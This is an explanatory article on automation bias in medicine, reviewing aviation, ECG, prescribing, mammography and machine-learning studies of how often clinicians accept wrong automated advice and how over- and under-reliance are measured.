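# Automation bias and explained machine-learning predictions in medicine and drug discovery

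## What are automation bias and appropriate reliance?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence, even when the output is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It now matters in medicine, where clinicians use clinical decision support (software that gives alerts, diagnoses, risk scores or treatment advice about a patient), and in drug discovery, where researchers use models to pick out promising compounds. Much of this software adds an explanation to its prediction, which here means any output meant to show why the model made that prediction, whether or not it does so correctly. Developers hope, among other things, that explanations will help users catch the model's mistakes.

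In a hypothetical case, a breathless man arrives in an emergency department, and a model classifies his chest X-ray as pneumonia. A heat map highlights a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. The haze is real, and pneumonia often looks like that, but the man has heart failure. His ankles are swollen, he has no fever, and a blood test in his record points to a strained heart. The physician looks at the highlighted patch, agrees that it looks like pneumonia, and prescribes antibiotics without checking further. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of this case when defining over-reliance, in which a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

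The physician had the information she needed to reject the prediction. Without the heat map, she might have opened the record or accepted the diagnosis anyway. One case cannot show whether the heat map affected her decision, so researchers compare how often people accept wrong predictions with and without explanations.

Heat maps, which colour the regions of an image estimated to have influenced the prediction most, are only one form of explanation. For a risk score, software more often lists influential factors, such as age or a laboratory value, and how much each raised or lowered the score. Some systems show earlier patients or images with known diagnoses that the model treats as similar to the current one. Language models can write a paragraph supporting an answer. A model that uses a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between named things) can show a path through it,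 such as from a drug to the protein it targets, and from that protein to a disease in which it plays a part.

### Two kinds of error

The physician who prescribed antibiotics made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from a system. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. She would have made an omission error if the software had missed a small nodule in the man's other lung and she had then overlooked it because no alert appeared.

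Both terms come from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people use a cockpit aid that is usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong directive for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

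The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed an average of 0.18, so the events were not hard to see. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses would make it 59%.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

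The two errors are worth distinguishing because an intervention that changes one may not change the other. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that those who had learned about both errors beforehand made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not make fewer omission errors. Students using a joystick differ greatly from clinicians, whose error rates need separate studies.

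Aviation researchers also speak of complacency, in which people watch an automated system too little because it usually works, and so miss faults they would have caught by hand. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, found that researchers disagree about whether complacency differs from automation bias. Some stress that the two arise from different causes and situations, while Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that they overlap and share underlying mechanisms of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably, which is convenient but blurs a distinction. Complacency describes many omission errors well, but it poorly describes an error like that of the physician in the constructed case, who looked at exactly the spot in question on the image and still went wrong.

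### Trust and reliance

Trust is what people feel or report about a system, and reliance is whether they accept or reject its predictions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes much the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The students in the flight simulator showed a looser mismatch. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives.

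Questionnaires predict only roughly how much people rely on an AI system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance and how often they followed the system's recommendation, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

This is one reason why a rise in reported trust is not a benefit in itself. The other, more basic reason is that even where trust does change behaviour, extra trust helps only when the prediction is right. If a hospital adds heat maps and finds that its doctors trust the software more, it still doesn't know whether they would stop at a wrong diagnosis. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers, Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less relied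 more on the underlying documents. This is only an association, and it could run in either direction, but it gives some reason for concern because the documents are where users would find out that the system was wrong.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting predictions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. People can fall short of it in two ways, and each has its own rate:

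- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong predictions that users accept.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of right predictions that users reject.

The over-reliance rate is calculated from the cases where the model was wrong, rather than all cases. If a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a user accepts 14 of those wrong predictions, the over-reliance rate is 70%.

The always-accept benchmark gives context for both rates. It is the accuracy a user would reach by accepting every prediction, which equals the model's own accuracy on the cases shown. In the flight simulator, the aid was correct for 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The aided students averaged 88.67 and the unaided students 83.68. The aid helped, but the aided students averaged only 0.67 points more than they would have scored by always following it.

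Even so, the students did not follow the aid blindly. On average, they responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events that the aid handled properly and to 5.64 of the 12 that it got wrong. Their correct responses in the second group made up for their errors in the first. People can therefore score near the benchmark without always following the aid.

The same problem arises when researchers add explanations to a prediction. In a constructed example, a model answers a yes-or-no question in 100 cases and is right in 80. Because there are only two answers, a user who rejects a wrong prediction always ends up with the right one.

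| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 1.25% |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 85% |
| Users' accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Always-accept benchmark | 80% | 80% |

Without explanations, users accept 76 right predictions and reject 6 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 79 right predictions and reject 3 wrong ones. Their accuracy is 82% both times, two points above the benchmark, but the share of wrong predictions they accept rises from 70% to 85%. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanations would seem to have made no difference.

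The total number of errors is unchanged, since users gained three right answers and lost three. But the explanations were supposed to help users tell right predictions from wrong ones, and users became worse at that. Without explanations, they accepted right predictions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones; with them, the gap is under 14 points. The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. Accuracy counts them equally, but whether three more accepted mistakes outweigh three fewer needless rejections depends on the disease and the treatment.

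A little algebra shows how general the difficulty is. Write *a* for the model's accuracy, *U* for the under-reliance rate and *O* for the over-reliance rate. For yes-or-no questions,

users' accuracy = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*).

When *a* is 0.8, a change in *U* affects accuracy four times as much as an equal change in *O*, which is why a drop of 3.75 points in under-reliance could cancel a rise of 15 points in over-reliance. This difference grows as the model becomes more accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time, users could go from rejecting every wrong prediction to accepting every one, and their accuracy would fall by only five points. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether reliance became more appropriate, and it is least informative for the most accurate models, which people have the most reason to use.

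In experiments, the overall rate of appropriate reliance can rise even when people don't get better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .515). The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

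Too few studies report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies because they measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

### Adding the first judgement

There is something the over-reliance rate leaves out. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia may have thought of pneumonia before she saw the model's output. She is still wrong, but the model did not lead her there. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two measures that also record what the user thought first. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which come to this:

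- Relative AI reliance looks only at cases where the user's first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the user ends up with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance looks only at cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the user keeps the right answer.

Both should be high. Suppose that the users in the 100-case example would have been right on their own in 60 of the 80 cases where the model is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, and that they never abandon an answer that the model shares. Of the 14 wrong predictions they accepted without explanations, eight matched a mistake they had already made. In the other six, they gave up a right answer. They therefore kept their right answer in six of 12 cases, so relative self-reliance was 50%. With explanations, they kept it in three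 of 12, or 25%. Relative AI reliance rose from 16 to 19 of the 20 cases where only the model was right, or from 80% to 95%. The explanations made users more willing to switch to the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a pattern like this in an experiment. Participants who saw explanations with similar examples had 0.3% to 32.9% higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval). Their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of participants who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval). These intervals are very wide, so the direction of the effects is better supported than their size.

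The older rates are still useful because the newer measures exclude every case in which the user and the model made the same mistake, and a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when both agree on it. The newer measures also require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence and 20 recruited novices. A clinician who opens a scan with the heat map already on it has made no first judgement to record, and may behave differently from a volunteer who has just written one down.

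## What did studies of earlier clinical decision support find?

Many early studies of clinical decision support compared clinicians who saw a system's advice with clinicians who got none. Researchers can make this comparison even when clinicians see the advice before forming their own view. The software computed a diagnosis from a heart trace, raised alerts about prescriptions or marked suspicious spots on mammograms. It mostly gave no reasons, so the results provide a baseline for the effect of wrong advice given without an explanation.

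### The pooled evidence

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on health care. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the details of the review. The search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. Few of these studies were designed to investigate automation bias, and few reported how often the software was right.

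Goddard pooled four health-care studies that scored well for quality and used similar methods. Three concerned electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that many machines interpret automatically. In Hillson's 1995 study, participants received ten short case descriptions with ECGs, and half of them also got computer reports. Tsai and colleagues (2003) had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation, and Southern's 2009 trial used a single misread ECG. In the fourth study, by Sowan in 2006, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

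| Study | Errors with wrong computer output | Errors without it | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| Tsai 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Sowan 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| Southern 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
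| Pooled | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

A relative risk of 1.26 means that errors were 26% more common when the computer was wrong than when there was no computer output. It doesn't mean that clinicians followed 26% of wrong advice. They made the errors 42% of the time without computer output, so on these figures the wrong advice accounts for only about one in five of the errors they made when they received it.

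Goddard calls the analysis small and indicative, which seems right. The nurses in Sowan's study were checking orders rather than considering a diagnosis, so it fits poorly with the others. Southern's trial had 105 participants but contributed 210 decisions to the pooled counts, apparently two per person. A doctor who misreads an ECG is also more likely to choose the wrong treatment, so those two decisions are not independent and the pooled interval is probably a little too narrow.

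In four other studies in the review, clinicians gave an answer before and after using a system. In 6% to 11% of all cases, their answer changed from right to wrong. In Friedman's 1999 study, clinicians lost the correct diagnosis in 6% of cases and gained it in 12%. The benefit was larger in Westbrook's 2005 study, where correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although answers changed from right to wrong in 7% of cases. These percentages are shares of all cases, so they are not over-reliance rates. The studies also had no control group, so clinicians might have changed some answers on a second look without any advice.

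The review also collected factors that seem to make automation bias more or less likely. The evidence was strongest for trust in the system and low confidence in one's own judgement. Inexperience, heavy workload and time pressure also appeared to increase the bias, though the findings on experience and difficulty were mixed. Berner's 2003 study found that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. Only one study in this part of the review, by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), bears directly on explanations. It found that people relied on a system more appropriately when they knew how it reached its output.

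### Electrocardiograms in trials and in practice

Southern's trial, reported in *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making* (2009), shows that wrong advice can change a treatment without clearly changing the diagnosis. At teaching conferences, 105 junior doctors heard a brief case and took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts had the same ECG, but some also had a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

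The wrong reading had no clear effect on how the doctors interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through the heart's arteries, compared with 10% of the others (P = 0.01). The difference remained among doctors who had read the ECG as showing ischaemia (54% compared with 25%, P = 0.048). Perhaps seeing the same reading from the computer made these doctors sure enough to act on a mistake they would have made anyway. A study that recorded only diagnoses would have missed this effect, though its size is very uncertain because the trial used only one ECG.

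A later paper, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), reported the effects of correct and incorrect advice separately. In its experiment, people interpreted ECGs more accurately overall when they saw the computer's proposed diagnoses. When they saw only one proposal, their accuracy rose if it was correct and fell substantially if it was wrong.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers records from ordinary primary care in one Swedish region, where ECG software had diagnosed one of these two abnormal heart rhythms in 988 patients. The diagnosis was wrong in 89 of them (9%). Physicians left 36 of the 89 uncorrected, an over-reliance rate of about 40%. Twelve patients then received inappropriate anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

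*Black Box Warning*, a paper about language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes another study that found a lower rate. Clinicians in that study accepted a quarter of wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

The Swedish researchers used existing patient records and had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 36 errors the physicians would have made unaided. The figures also include no omission errors, since every patient in the study had a positive computer diagnosis. They do show that physicians responsible for real patients failed to catch wrong computer readings, and that some of those patients received treatment they should not have had.

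Clinicians often say that they distrust these readings. Most of those interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* did not trust current ECG software, and some had learned during training to ignore it. They were not the physicians in the Swedish study, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Still, a hospital would be unwise to assume that clinicians who say they distrust the software are protected from automation bias.

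### Prescribing

Goddard's own experiment recorded how 26 general practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom changed their prescriptions after seeing a simulated system's advice. For each of 20 hypothetical cases online, the GPs typed a prescription, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was right in 14 cases and wrong in six, and the software randomly chose which cases got wrong advice.

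Across the 520 decisions, correct prescriptions rose from 262 (50.4%) to 303 (58.3%). GPs switched from a wrong answer to a right one 68 times and from right to wrong 27 times. Those 27 switches make up 5.2% of all decisions, or 17.3% of the 156 in which the advice was wrong.

The first judgements described in the previous section can be used to estimate how often a GP who had the right answer gave it up, which neither percentage measures. Because the wrong advice was random, the GPs should have started with the right answer in about half of the 156 cases with wrong advice, or 79. On that assumption, they abandoned it in about 34% of those cases. By the same reasoning, they started with a wrong answer in about 181 of the 364 cases with right advice, and corrected it in about 38% of them. So they were only slightly more likely to take good advice than to give in to bad advice. Goddard's own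 test gave a similar result. Among switches that changed whether an answer was right, the proportion that were harmful did not differ significantly from 30%, the proportion of advice that was wrong.

The GPs improved because most of the advice was right. Accepting all of it would have made 70% of their prescriptions correct, but they reached only 58.3%. They lost more correct prescriptions by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice.

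The study was small. Goddard had calculated that it needed 72 participants, but when a mailing company wrote to 3,005 GPs, only 23 clicked through to the website. More experienced GPs switched less often, and those who trusted the simulator switched more often, but neither group differed significantly in harmful switches (p = 0.07 for both). With only 27 harmful switches in total, the experiment was unlikely to show what causes them.

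*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) had more participants and separated omission from commission errors. The researchers asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe. A third of the cases had no alerts. In another third, an alert correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. In the rest, the software failed to flag it and raised a false alert about a safe medicine.

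The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong. They were told to double-check with the system's built-in drug reference, and to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. An omission error meant prescribing the unsafe medicine, and a commission error meant leaving out the safe one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
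| Commission errors | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine about half the time. Correct alerts prevented most of those errors. When the software failed, students missed more unsafe medicines than they would have with no software, and they left out the safe medicine in almost two thirds of cases. They still distinguished between true and false alerts to some extent, accepting over 90% of the true ones and 64% of the false ones.

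The students made 320 prescribing errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect ones, including errors unrelated to the alerts. If those rates held generally, alerts would reduce total errors as long as they were incorrect in fewer than about 40% of cases. Real systems might easily stay below that rate, since each "incorrect" case in the experiment combined a missed danger with a false alarm.

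But the rates might not hold in practice. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias increases as automation becomes more accurate, because people stop expecting failures. A more reliable system would then fail less often, but users would be more likely to miss each failure. An experiment in which the system fails in half of the assisted cases can't show how large that effect is. It also can't show how experienced prescribers would behave with real patients, because few of the students had any training in electronic prescribing and their mistakes affected no patients.

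### Mammography

Computer-aided detection marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer, and radiologists then decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. False marks are common. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. The mammograms came from earlier screening rounds with a negative result, but 31 of the women later turned out to have cancer. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, and it also put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 cases without cancer.

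With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the cases without cancer, up from 16.9%. That amounts to 58 more cancers found and 118 more needless recalls. The overall recall figures do not show whether the radiologists were acting on the software's false marks or had become more cautious in general.

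The opposite worry is that radiologists will overlook a cancer because the software did not mark it. Lyell and colleagues cite two studies by Alberdi, Povyakalo and their co-workers, from 2004 and 2013, as evidence of these omission errors. Findings in the wider literature vary more. Goddard found four studies in which inaccurate marks made readers worse both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy cases, and four in which readers found more cancers but cleared fewer healthy cases. Other studies found no automation bias.

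Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, suggest that the marks may make over-reliance worse because they draw the eye to one place and cover some of the tissue around it. But automation bias in mammography can also occur without marks. Dratsch and colleagues found it in 2023 when a simulated AI system only suggested a rating.

In one study of routine use, radiologists had little trouble dismissing false marks. They rejected 97.4% of all marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology. The software still increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. One reason radiologists can dismiss false marks is that American rules require them to interpret the images before seeing any marks, so they can compare the marks with their own judgment. Moberg's 2001 study, which found no automation bias, offers another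 reason. The software's false marks mostly fell on features that readers would not have mistaken for cancer, so readers could easily disregard them.

### How hard the advice is to check

Medical students accepted 64% of false prescribing alerts, while practising radiologists rejected nearly every mark on a mammogram. Experience and the large number of false marks may each explain part of that gap. Another likely factor is verification complexity, the researchers' term for how hard it is for a user to check whether the software is right. A radiologist can often dismiss a marked spot at a glance. A student who doubts an alert has to open the drug reference, find the relevant warning and compare it with the patient's history. Someone who doubts a computer's reading of an ECG may have to interpret the whole trace again, which requires the skill the software was meant to supplement.

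Human-factors researchers had mostly expected the problem to come from divided attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for a person's attention. But Lyell and colleagues point out that automation bias also appears in some single tasks and not in others. In a systematic review by two members of their team, the single tasks that produced it were typically diagnostic ones where the automation was hard to check. Doing several tasks at once may therefore matter because it makes checking harder. The association between bias and difficulty of checking comes from very different studies, few of them in health care, and it doesn't prove that easier checking would reduce the bias. It fits the theory that people skip a check when it takes too much effort.

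The prescribing experiment tried to test part of this idea. Its simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of relevant information, and its complex cases had eight and 17. Students made about as many omission and commission errors in both. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no significant difference either. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex cases were not hard enough, because students without alerts missed about as many unsafe medicines in the complex cases as in the simple ones. The result is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of verification complexity.

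Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Lyell and colleagues also describe experiments outside medicine in which some people looked at all the information they needed to see that the automation was wrong but followed it anyway.

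## Do clinicians follow wrong advice from machine-learning systems?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples to make predictions, and some now match specialists at particular tasks, such as classifying medical images. Clinicians may therefore have more reason to follow their advice than they had with older software. To test how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers have used both real models and advice that they wrote themselves and attributed to a model. Some of the systems displayed an explanation, but none of these experiments varied it.

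### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from a normal result to a likely cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

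| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is steep at every level, but it doesn't measure how many errors the wrong suggestions caused. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the figures near 80% are for mammograms with correct suggestions, not for radiologists working alone. Unaided radiologists would probably have misrated some of the 12 mammograms too.

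The figures also give only an upper limit on over-reliance, because a radiologist can reject a wrong rating and then choose another wrong one. That limit is 80.2% for the inexperienced radiologists and 54.5% for the very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, used a stricter score, counting an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

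The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to make the system credible. A radiologist who has agreed with ten suggestions in a row has some reason to check the eleventh less carefully. Something similar could happen in a hospital where software works well for months and then starts to fail. But the experiment had no group that saw errors from the beginning, so the results only describe people whom the researchers had just encouraged to trust the system. The early correct suggestions may not have mattered much. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions, and the order did not affect whether they accepted later ones.

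In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. These omission errors suggest that a missing prompt can mislead a reader as badly as a false one. The study was small, though, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

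### Advice from a machine or from a colleague

People also follow bad advice from other people, so some of what looks like automation bias may have little to do with automation. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with a short case history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but about half of the participants read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The descriptions said both sources were as accurate as an expert.

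The advice was wrong in two of each participant's eight cases. The label made no significant difference to how often people reached the right diagnosis. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower in quality on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much, another case in which people's trust in advice did not match their reliance on it.

Gaube and colleagues report how many physicians accepted both pieces of wrong advice and how many rejected both. Because each physician saw exactly two pieces of wrong advice, these figures also give the over-reliance rate. The under-reliance rate can then be derived from the difference between physicians' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, which was about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others.

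| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Over-reliance rate (calculated) | 50% | 62% |
| Under-reliance rate (calculated) | 10% | 25% |

Radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses, even though reading X-rays is their job. Some would have made the same mistakes on their own, but the experiment had no group without advice, so the number is unknown. It also included abnormalities in places where physicians often overlook them, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. In two such cases, the gap in physicians' accuracy between right and wrong advice was especially large. Every wrong diagnosis also came with plausible supporting findings, which were designed to make it persuasive. The researchers did not test the diagnoses without those findings, so how much the findings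 influenced physicians is unknown.

The equal effect of the two labels helps in judging simulated systems, because it suggests that physicians respond mainly to a plausible suggestion in front of them and less to beliefs about what AI can do. The problem is still no less serious for hospitals. Physicians usually ask a colleague for an opinion after looking at the case, as Gaube and colleagues point out, while software can show its suggestion first and do so for every patient.

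### Wrong advice from a language model

The experiments on images presented a suggestion with every case. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to have access to ChatGPT's unchanged recommendations. For the other half, they inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

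The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

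Those averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, first-choice accuracy on the other three would be about 62%, 29 points lower than in the comparison group. Physicians who never consulted the model could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

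The course did not fully protect these physicians from being influenced by wrong advice. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without the model, so the 29-point difference measures the effect of replacing good advice with bad advice, which is bound to be larger than the effect of bad advice compared with none. A later trial tested a behavioural nudge as a remedy for automation bias.

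### Pathologists and the pull of a number

Much clinical advice is a number, and clinicians can move their own estimates towards it without accepting it outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a model's estimate on the screen, along with marks on the cells it had detected and some prototype examples as an explanation. The estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a real model that the researchers had trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the study images and often far off on the rest.

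Without a time limit, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the model. But a pathologist often needs to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and for one kind of DNA sequencing the threshold is 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had disagreed with the model about whether a sample met this threshold changed their estimate to agree with it. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

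Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 changes in 560 cases), within the 6% to 11% range in Goddard's review. Like Goddard's figures, this is a share of all cases rather than an over-reliance rate. Some of the 38 changes may also have happened by chance, since no group repeated the task unaided.

The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information that one has already seen. A common measure is the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

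weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the AI and 1 if they adopt its number. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on the same idea and found a weight of 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's estimate had less influence when it was poor, but it still had some.

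These weights are probably too high, because the expert and the AI were judging the same image and a fresh estimate would tend to resemble the AI's number even if the expert had never seen that number. Still, experts may move part of the way towards a wrong number, which a simple count of accepted and rejected predictions would miss.

### Time pressure

For half of the images, the pathologists had only ten seconds. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. A related score for reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). There were 19 harmful changes across the threshold out of 280 in each condition. However, those answers were further from the true value under time pressure, by 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

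This evidence is weaker than it might look. The reliance score counts any change from the first estimate, even one away from the AI's. If a pathologist says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist then says 10%, the score is 0.25 even though the pathologist did not rely on the AI's number. Hurried estimates are likely to be more erratic, which alone could raise the score. The difference in the size of the errors is based on 19 estimates per condition.

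Research outside medicine is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Goddard's review of clinical studies listed time pressure as a likely cause of automation bias. These findings make it plausible that hurried clinicians rely more on a model's advice, but don't show that they follow wrong advice more often.

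### Experience

Experience has a more consistent effect. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Gaube's radiologists rejected more wrong advice than physicians who read X-rays less often. Among the pathologists, the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under five years to more than 15, although only two pathologists had under five years.

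Results differ between studies on whether enough experience removes the effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans had no aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) but came with a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 both times, so the false findings seem not to have swayed them.

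How hard the advice was to check may again explain the difference from Dratsch's result. Some of the false aneurysms were harmless variations in the shape of a blood vessel, which a specialist can recognise by looking at the marked spot. A BI-RADS category depends more on judgement, so a radiologist who doubts it may find nothing on the image to confirm or refute it. The aneurysm study was also small, and 30 readings may be too few to detect a modest effect.

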